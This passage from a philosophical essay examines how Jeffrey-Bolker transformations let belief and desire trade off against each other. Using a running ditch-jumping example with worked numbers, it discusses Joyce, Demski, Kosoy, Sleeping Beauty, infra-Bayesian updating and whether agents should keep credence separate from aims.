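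The theorem assumes that Ruth can compare her confidence in any two propositions, which no real person can do. Joyce regards this as an idealisation and thinks it enough that a reasonable agent could extend her actual comparisons to a complete ranking. A more basic objection is that Joyce assumes what Ramsey and Savage hoped to derive. He accepts that he does, but thinks it wrong to reduce the laws of rational belief to the laws of rational desire, partly because theorists who attempt it have to demand preferences that nobody could reasonably have.

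Savage's fanciful acts are one source of such preferences. Joyce takes a worse example from Peter Fishburn's theory, which requires an act that would make a person indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life in the next five minutes and a thousand years of peace and prosperity. Joyce advises readers not to try too hard to think of one. Judging which of two letters is more likely is surely easier than forming preferences about such an act.

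Joyce's version also helps when Ruth is certain that she will take the bridge. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of every other act is then undefined, so she can't say that jumping would have been better than wading across. Joyce instead uses a Rényi-Popper measure, a kind of conditional probability that can have a value even when the condition has probability 0. His theorem also covers both ways of supposing an act, as news or as a cause, so it supports both evidential and causal decision theory.

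One could instead accept that the probabilities aren't unique. A reply in the discussion below *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* describes this as a built-in form of imprecision. But people usually call a credence imprecise when the evidence is vague or sparse. The range of credences that Bolker transformations allow Ruth depends on how much better or worse things could be, not on her evidence about the ditch. Adding a remote chance of paradise and catastrophe reduced that range nearly to a single credence, even though she learned nothing about her jumping.

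Another comment suggests leaving preferences out of the foundations and taking probability and desirability as given, subject to the usual axioms and the averaging formula. Neither could then be exchanged for the other, but the theory would not explain how we know which probabilities an agent has.

### Does an agent need a utility function?

Demski thinks Jeffrey's theory supports a more radical change, which is to stop deriving desirabilities from the utilities of complete physical worlds. He argues that an embedded agent doesn't start with complete descriptions of the physical world. She has beliefs and preferences about tables, chairs and friends, and Jeffrey's theory lets her assign desirabilities to propositions about these things directly. The theory doesn't require complete worlds to exist at all. The view Demski opposes starts with complete physical descriptions, uses a computable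 function to assign each one a utility, and averages these utilities to get the desirability of anything less specific. An agent who cares about beauty would then need a utility function that could find the beautiful things in a description of particles.

His other objection concerns computability. Suppose an agent gets 10 if she ever pushes a certain button and −10 if she never does. No program can compute this utility from a day-by-day record of an endless future. If she never pushes the button, the program will keep looking for the day she did. But it may be easy to compute her expectations. Say she gives probability 1/4 to pushing it on the first day, 1/8 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never. At the start, her expected utility is 0. After one day without a push it is −3.33, after two days −6, and after three about −7.78. She can update these figures without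 ever evaluating a complete future. (An agent who chose by them would push the button at once.)

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, finds the case for abandoning utility functions weak. She agrees that making utility depend on microscopic physics is a problem, but thinks Jeffrey's theory offers at most a hint of a solution. It doesn't specify a language for the propositions or explain how the agent should revise their desirabilities as she learns. One could also define a utility function on the large-scale things the agent cares about, and let her learn physics as a more detailed account of how those things behave.

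Kosoy also shows that expectations can be as hard to compute as utilities. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the button is pushed on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. For any finite number of days, we can calculate the probability of each possible record by running programs for that many steps. But the probability that the button is ever pushed is the probability that a random program eventually stops. This number, known as Chaitin's constant, is uncomputable, so the agent's expected utility is too.

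Demski replies that he wants to allow as many rational preferences as possible, to avoid excluding any that people have. He would treat the expectations like the prices in a logical inductor, which are never exactly right but become harder to exploit. Kosoy doubts that uncomputable utilities are worth the trouble. With such utilities, there may be no best policy. For instance, if the reward for pushing the button grew slightly each day, pushing it on any day would be worse than pushing it the day after, and never pushing it would be worst of all.

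Her counterexample shows that Jeffrey's theory doesn't remove the computational problem in general. Demski's point about where an agent's preferences start seems better, and it also explains his interest in the exchange. He describes a utility function as something that turns any probability distribution into an expected value, including distributions the agent doesn't hold. Jeffrey's agent needs only preferences that fit her present beliefs, and those preferences don't fully determine her probabilities and desirabilities. But having a utility function wouldn't make them any more determinate. If Ruth assigned a utility to every complete world, the formula for V′ would apply to those utilities too.

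### When the agent's values change

So far, desirabilities have changed only because we described the same preferences differently. London and Mohseni use Jeffrey's theory to study agents who think harder about what they value. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both want it. At first, each sees only two possibilities, dividing it or fighting over it, and considers them equally good. On reflection, the arborist realises that she mainly wants the seeds, and the baker realises that he wants the rind for his pastries. "We divide the orange" now splits into two propositions, and the one in which she gets the seeds and he gets the rind is better for both than fighting.

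The single algebra suits reflection well because it already contains the finer propositions that the agent comes to consider. To reason in advance about the result of reflection, she needs some expectation about her future desirabilities. London and Mohseni require that the present desirability of an act equal the average of what she thinks it might be after reflection, so she can expect to change her mind, but not in a particular direction.

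Suppose jumping is worth 4 to Ruth on her original scale, and she hasn't considered whether to aim for the grass or the reeds. She expects that, once she has thought about it, one will be worth 6 and the other 2, but she doesn't yet know which. If she jumps without thinking, she can expect only the average, 4, whereas if she thinks first, she can choose the better one and get 6. London and Mohseni prove that this kind of reflection always has positive expected value if the agent is uncertain about the result and is considering one of her best options.

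They also assume that the decision to reflect does not itself provide any information, and accept that this assumption could be false. It may well be false for Ruth. If she stands at the edge comparing landing places, she may lose her nerve, and jumping will then be worth less than 4 wherever she aims.

The principle about future desirabilities also depends on which of the equivalent descriptions of an agent we use. On the scale where jumping was worth 1 to Ruth, she might think that after reflection it will be worth either 3 or −1, with equal probability. The average is 1, as the principle requires. With *c* = −0.1, the two values become 4.29 and −0.91, which average 1.69, but jumping is now worth 1.11. In London and Mohseni's model, the odds on each result of reflection are separate from the algebra of propositions, so the transformation doesn't adjust them. Ruth and the woman who expects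 to fall in have the same preferences today, but if they give the same odds to the same results of reflection, they can't both satisfy the principle. The model therefore needs one of the additions that make desirability unique.

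## Does the exchange show that belief depends on desire?

Ruth's credence that she would land if she jumped was 0.8. Two other women with exactly her preferences had credences of 0.27 and 0.98. Nobody changed her mind to produce those figures, because a Bolker transformation only redescribes an agent. The existence of several descriptions doesn't by itself make Ruth's beliefs depend on her desires. To decide whether they do, we need to know what a credence is. It could be whatever number best explains an agent's preferences, a state of mind with standards of its own, or a measure of how much the agent cares about each possible world.

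### Credence as the best explanation of preference

If preferences are our only basis for assigning probabilities and desirabilities, and several pairs fit them equally well, choosing one pair is a convention. Lyle Zynda argued for a version of this view in 2000, starting from a simpler exchange. Savage's theorem derives a single probability function from an agent's preferences, but Zynda pointed out that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that aren't probabilities, if we change the rule that combines them with utilities. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, give the example of replacing each probability *p* below 1 with 1/(1 − *p*) − 2. A credence of 0.8 becomes 3, 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.2 becomes −0.75. The new numbers violate the axioms of probability but rank propositions in the same order.

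Zynda responds that the only real features of an agent's beliefs are those that every fitting description shares. It may be a fact that Ruth thinks rain is more likely than snow, but how much more likely depends only on the chosen scale. Meacham and Weisberg object that this discards too much. Someone can decide instantly whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but needs longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The natural explanation is that the gap in confidence is huge in the first case and tiny in the second. Zynda's view also rules out comparing two people's confidence in the same claim, which makes it hard to explain why one of them asserts it and the other doesn't.

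In Jeffrey's theory, the same response would discard even more, because a Bolker transformation can change which of two propositions is more probable. Ruth thought it more likely that she would jump and land (0.40) than that she would jump and fall in (0.10). The woman with the gloomier credences gave these 0.12 and 0.33. If only the shared features are real, there is no fact about which result Ruth thinks more likely, only about how she compares the probabilities of equally desirable propositions.

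Elliott, in *Realism and representations in decision theory*, asks when two descriptions of an agent differ only in notation and when they are different psychological models. The formula 1/(1 − *p*) − 2 looks like notation, since one rule converts everybody's numbers. No such rule turns the gloomy woman's 0.27 into Ruth's 0.8, because the conversion depends on how desirable the woman finds landing and falling in. A conventionalist can consistently say that we should convert credences and desirabilities only together, but then we learn almost nothing from a credence reported without the matching desirabilities.

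Meacham and Weisberg also reject the general idea that if credences and utilities fit someone's preferences, that person must have them. We can describe a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller, but that doesn't make it one. In another of their examples, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all of Moriarty's credences and utilities but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her to be in danger, yet he prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Savage's theorem still assigns him his old credences because his preferences haven't changed.

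Anyone who thinks this case is impossible needs a further assumption connecting preferences with beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg argue that no such assumption works. If it is an empirical claim about people, the evidence is against it. For instance, many shoppers will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. If it is a stipulation about the word "credence", anyone who has credences maximises expected utility by definition, and advice to do so is pointless.

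The stipulation seems especially artificial where people already work with two sets of numbers. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* mentions that professional traders often price financial products as if losses were more likely than they are, because this simplifies the mathematics. Suppose a share costs $100 and will be worth either $120 or $90 tomorrow. A trader thinks it will rise with probability 0.6, so she expects it to be worth $108 on average. To price an option on the share, she uses the probability that would make its average value tomorrow equal today's price. That probability is 1/3, since 1/3 × 120 + 2/3 × 90 = 100. She therefore prices an option that pays $20 if the share rises at about $6.67, although she expects it to pay $12 on average. The 1/3 includes an adjustment for investors' dislike of risk, so if a colleague asks her how likely a rise is, she will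 still say 0.6.

### Credence as a state in its own right

The trader's answer suggests that her credence is separate from her trading. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that we should treat credence as a basic notion and stop trying to define it by preference. They imagine a Zen monk who is indifferent to everything. He has no preferences that could reveal what he thinks, but he may still think that rain is likely.

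Jaynes derived the rules of probability from the requirement that reasoning be consistent, without mentioning preferences. He knew that probabilities and losses affect a decision only through their product, but he still introduced probability first. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, also proposes starting with belief, by deriving a rule for what to prefer from a probability function justified by its accuracy.

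On this view, Ruth's preferences are only part of the evidence for her credences, because beliefs are also connected with memory, perception, anger and fear. Meacham and Weisberg mention people who know that cockroaches are harmless but would rather leave the room than brush one off a desk. An observer who relied only on their choices would conclude that they thought cockroaches were dangerous.

Preference functionalism uses a person's preferences to determine which number measures their confidence in a proposition. Someone who takes credence as basic needs another way to determine it. Joyce's method of comparing the proposition with many equally likely ones is a candidate, though nobody's confidence is fine-grained enough to distinguish 0.800 from 0.801. Meacham and Weisberg think it is enough to start from the everyday notion of confidence and let psychologists refine it. Their approach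 leaves open whether people have anything as precise as a probability function, but it gives no reason to think that people's confidence is partly desire.

### Probability as a measure of caring

The view that comes closest to making belief a kind of desire started with Wei Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*. Dai describes probabilities as weights on possible histories of the world and considers several accounts of what the weights mean. The usual account is that one world is real and the weights express beliefs about which one it is. Dai finds this puzzling because it seems arbitrary which world is real, and we have no information about whatever process decides it.

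Another of Dai's suggestions is that all possible worlds are real, and that a world's weight is how much the agent cares about it. Standard decision theory multiplies probability by utility, so this weight can replace probability in the calculation. The weight may still be arbitrary, but people are allowed to have arbitrary values. *What does probability really mean*, a later forum question, contrasts this "measure of caring" with an "objective reality-fluid", which would make some worlds more real than others regardless of what anyone thought of them. Its author reports that many readers of the forum seem to prefer the caring measure, but has reservations about it.

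Vladimir Nesov connects Dai's suggestion with the Bolker transformation. He argues that a prior and a utility function both help determine an agent's preferences, and since they can be exchanged for each other, neither is more objective than the other. But he notes that an agent with given preferences can use only probabilities that fit them. He also limits the argument to agents whose way of making decisions is already settled. He says probability is much more of a separate concept for someone who has only a world in front of her and a vague idea of how to act in it.

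The second qualification matters a great deal for Ruth because she reaches the ditch without a complete ranking of propositions. She works out her preferences partly by estimating how likely she is to fall in.

### Can learning separate the exchanged pairs?

Bayes' rule alone doesn't distinguish Ruth from a transformed counterpart, although one would expect learning to do so if credence is a state with its own standards. Suppose Ruth inherits an apple tree. A healthy tree bears apples each year with probability 0.8 and a sick one with probability 0.2, and she gives each possibility a credence of 1/2. She cares only about the tree's health, and she values a healthy tree at 10 and a sick one at −10. A Bolker transformation with *c* = 0.05 gives her counterpart a credence of 0.75 that the tree is healthy and 0.25 that it is sick. The counterpart values a healthy tree at 6.67 and a sick one at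 −20.

After one good year, Ruth's credence that the tree is healthy is 0.8 and her counterpart's is 0.923. Another Bolker transformation connects these new credences, so the two women still have the same preferences. However many harvests they see, the counterpart's odds that the tree is healthy remain three times Ruth's. Their forecasts nevertheless converge:

| Good years minus bad years | Ruth: tree is healthy | Counterpart: tree is healthy | Ruth: apples next year | Counterpart: apples next year |
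|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.650 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.923 | 0.680 | 0.754 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.791 | 0.797 |
| 5 | 0.9990 | 0.9997 | 0.7994 | 0.7998 |

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind in 1962. Suppose two people with countably additive probabilities update on the same observations by Bayes' rule, and neither gives probability 0 to anything the other thinks possible. Then each should be certain that their probabilities for all future observations will become arbitrarily close. A Bolker transformation never turns a positive probability into 0, so the theorem covers Ruth and her counterpart.

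The reason for the convergence weakens the case that evidence drives desire out of belief. A transformation changes the probability of an observation only if the observation would be good or bad news. After five more good years than bad ones, the tree is worth 9.98 to Ruth. Another harvest would raise that to 9.995, and a failure would lower it to 9.92. Next year's crop would hardly be good or bad news, so the transformation barely affects her forecast. The two women can still disagree about an observation as long as it matters to them.

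They may also disagree forever about things that no observation will settle, such as the results of jumps that neither woman makes. If Ruth would love it to be true that her grandmother planted the tree, and no record survives, her credence could stay at 1/2 and her counterpart's at 3/4. The theorem also doesn't apply to someone who gives zero weight to what the other thinks possible. On the caring view, a man might care only about worlds in which apple trees stop bearing next year. If a good year follows and he then cares only about worlds in which they stop the year after, the caring view implies that he isn't mistaken and is just attached to different worlds, whereas most people would say that he keeps getting it wrong.

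A known chance separates the women at once. Suppose Ruth knows that she has a 0.8 chance of landing whenever she jumps. By the Principal Principle, that should be her credence too. With the figures from the ditch, where landing was worth 7 to her and jumping 1, a transformed credence that she will land if she jumps is

0.8 × (1 + 7*c*) / (1 + *c*),

which is 0.8 only if *c* is 0. A long record of jumps would do nearly as well, since her counterparts would expect success rates of 27 per cent and 98 per cent.

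However, the Principal Principle is a rule about belief and doesn't follow from Ruth's preferences. Someone who treats the choice between pairs as a convention could give the counterparts a rule that multiplies every chance by the appropriate factor. The counterparts would then act exactly as Ruth does, but each would need a different rule and would have to revise it whenever their desires changed. Zynda allows that considerations such as simplicity might single out one description as the true one, and this is a good place to apply them. The principle also identifies only what Ruth ought to believe. If she were overconfident, it would give the wrong answer about what she does believe.

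An observer can't tell from a choice alone whether a belief or a desire explains it, but in practice can often tell from how the person responds to evidence. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes Bart, who buys bonds instead of shares. He may dread losing his retirement savings, or he may have grown up during a financial crash and overestimate the chance of another. If someone shows him a century of returns and he starts buying shares, the second explanation is more likely.

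### Sleeping Beauty

Frequencies are less helpful when the number of observers varies. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga made famous in 2000, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed tails? "Halfers" say 1/2, because the coin is fair and she knew that she would wake either way. "Thirders" say 2/3 (and so 1/3 for heads), because if the experiment were run many times, about two-thirds of her wakings would follow tails.

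Suppose that at each waking someone offers her a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed tails. If she buys at price *x* whenever she wakes, she loses *x* after heads and gains 1 − *x* twice after tails. If she adds up the gains from both wakings, her expected gain is

½ × (−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 1.5*x*,

so she should pay up to 2/3. If she cares about the average gain per waking, it is ½ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*, and she should pay up to 1/2.

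Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory answers the problem with this calculation alone. An agent uses the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds, here 1/2 for each result of the toss. She treats her decision as linked with that of every agent who would reach it by the same reasoning, including herself at another waking, and chooses the one that best serves her goals. She never needs a credence about the coin that takes account of her being awake. Armstrong holds that once the decision problem is fully specified, a few principles settle the different versions of Sleeping Beauty. Those principles work only for identical agents, and his theory extends the solution to agents who differ. He claims that agents who follow the theory make certain gains, but not that it is the ideal theory of rational choice.

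This fits the caring view well. When Beauty has to act, her choice depends on whether she adds gains or averages them, which is a question about what she wants, even though halfers and thirders seem to disagree about a fact. *Probabilities are not the right concept* is a forum post that builds partly on Dai's ideas. Its author is sympathetic to defining probability by bets in general, and doubts that there is anything more to probabilities than that. A commenter replies that winning hypothetical bets is a different concept from measuring how likely something is.

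Beauty's prices support the commenter. The highest price she should pay depends both on her credence in tails and on how many times she counts a purchase made after tails:

| Credence in tails on waking | Weight of a purchase after tails | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 4/5 |

A price of 2/3 fits a halfer who counts both purchases and a thirder who counts only the present one. As before, probability can be exchanged for utility because only their product affects the price. This can happen without memory loss. If a bookmaker told Ruth that he would double her stake whenever a fair coin landed tails, she would pay up to 2/3 for a ticket on tails and still think the coin fair.

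Anthropic decision theory shows that Beauty can act well without settling her credence, but it doesn't show that she has none. The view that her credence should depend only on evidence and accuracy also faces a difficulty. Suppose we give her credence *t* in tails a Brier penalty each time she wakes. If we add up the penalties from all her wakings, the expected total is ½*t*² + ½ × 2(1 − *t*)², which is lowest when *t* is 2/3. If we average over wakings, the expected penalty is ½*t*² + ½(1 − *t*)², which is lowest when *t* is 1/2. We again have to choose between adding and averaging, even though no bets are involved. That choice need not reflect what Beauty wants, but the goal of accuracy doesn't settle it either.

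### When updating depends on utility

Desire plays a larger role in infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy has developed for agents whose hypotheses don't include the truth. In this theory, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, which may describe one part of the world and leave the rest open. This is useful for an agent like Emmy, who is too small to model everything. The agent judges each policy by its lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, and chooses the policy for which this minimum is highest.

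Ellsberg's urn, with its 30 red balls and unknown mix of 60 black and yellow ones, shows what happens when such an agent learns something. Suppose someone draws a ball and will tell Ruth whether it is yellow. If it isn't, she can bet on red or on black, and a correct bet pays $100. Before the draw, the worst-case expected winnings of her two plans are:

| Prize if the ball is yellow | Plan to bet on red | Plan to bet on black |
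|---|---|---|
| nothing | $33.33 | $0 |
| $100 | $33.33 | $66.67 |

If yellow pays nothing, the worst case for a bet on black is an urn with no black balls. If yellow pays $100, a shortage of black balls doesn't matter, because a yellow ball, which also pays, takes the place of each missing black one. So Ruth should plan to bet on red if yellow pays nothing and on black if yellow pays $100.

Now she hears that the ball isn't yellow. To carry out her plan, she has to respond differently in the two cases, although they differ only in what a yellow ball would have paid. Kosoy's updating rule allows this. For each distribution in the set, the agent keeps the probabilities of what is still possible and the utility she expected from what she has now ruled out. If the set contains only one distribution, that utility is the same for both bets, so it makes no difference and the rule reduces to Bayes'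 rule. If the set contains several, the utility varies between them and can change which one is the worst case. Kosoy says the correct update for such beliefs depends on the utility function and, in some sense, even on the agent's policy.

Ruth could instead update every distribution by Bayes' rule and ignore the yellow prize. Her probability for red would then range from 1/3 to 1 and her probability for black from 0 to 2/3, so she would bet on red whether or not yellow would have paid $100. This keeps her utilities out of her beliefs, but if yellow would have paid $100, she abandons a plan that she had good reason to make. The example shows that an agent with imprecise beliefs who guards against the worst case can't always both keep her utilities out of updating and stick to her plans. It gives no reason for desires to affect updating if the agent has precise credences or is willing to change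 her plans. Ruth's original set of distributions also came from what she knew about the urn and did not depend on the prizes.

Kosoy has also applied the theory to duplication. In one example, a robot presses a button and sees a red or a blue light, each with probability 1/2. If its policy is to copy itself after red, then on average two-thirds of the resulting robots will remember red, but if its policy is to copy itself after blue, only one-third will. What a typical robot remembers therefore depends on what the robots do after the light comes on. An ordinary Bayesian model of an environment can't represent this dependence. Kosoy argues that an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can, and that the robots then needn't agree on a method of counting minds, because the methods are like different frames of reference. She presents some of this as an unchecked conjecture.

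### Should an agent keep its beliefs apart from its aims?

Abram Demski has a more general worry about separating belief from desire. An agent that tries to maximise utility in the world and accuracy in its own beliefs looks to him like two agents with different goals. If it could redesign itself or build a successor, the part that maximises utility might have no reason to preserve the part that maximises accuracy.

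One reason to keep belief separate from desire is that separate beliefs are easier to share. Suppose the evidence supports a 0.3 probability of rain. A farmer values rain at 7 and dry weather at −3, while a couple planning an outdoor wedding values them at −7 and 3. A Bolker transformation with *c* = 0.1 would give the farmer a credence of 0.51 in rain and the couple a credence of 0.09. Each would choose as before, but a neighbour who didn't know what they wanted couldn't use either number, whereas all of them could use a forecast of 0.3.

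Beliefs are also easier to correct when they are kept separate from desires. Suppose Ruth buys waterproof trousers, which raise the utility of falling in from −20 to −10 on her original scale. She changes that utility and leaves her credences alone. Her gloomy counterpart's credence that she will land if she jumps was 0.27. If *c* stays at −0.1, that credence rises to 0.4, although she is no more able to clear the ditch than before. Another value of *c* would keep that credence at 0.27, but her credence that she will take the bridge would then rise from 0.55 to about 0.63. A comment on *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* says that nobody knows a better way to find the right combination of probability and utility than to get each of them right individually.

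Separating belief from desire also protects against wishful thinking. The counterpart with a credence of 0.98 in landing chooses well only because she dreads falling in far more than Ruth does. People who talk themselves into confidence rarely come to dread failure correspondingly more. If Ruth adopted the 0.98 and kept her own utilities, jumping would seem to be worth 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−20) = 9.4. If her real chance of landing were 0.7, jumping would be worth 1, and she should take the bridge, which is worth 2.

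These are all practical reasons, and Demski could accept them. An agent that cared only about utility would usually want accurate beliefs and would design itself accordingly, but it would make exceptions. Confidence improves Ruth's jumping, so if she could make herself certain of success, she would fall one time in ten instead of one in four. An agent whose only goal was utility would make itself certain if it could. Demski's objection has less force against someone who treats accuracy as a standard for judging beliefs, as Konek and Levinstein do, since a standard is not a second goal. Ruth can then admit that false certainty would help her across and still judge it to be a mistake, though she will fall more often as a result.
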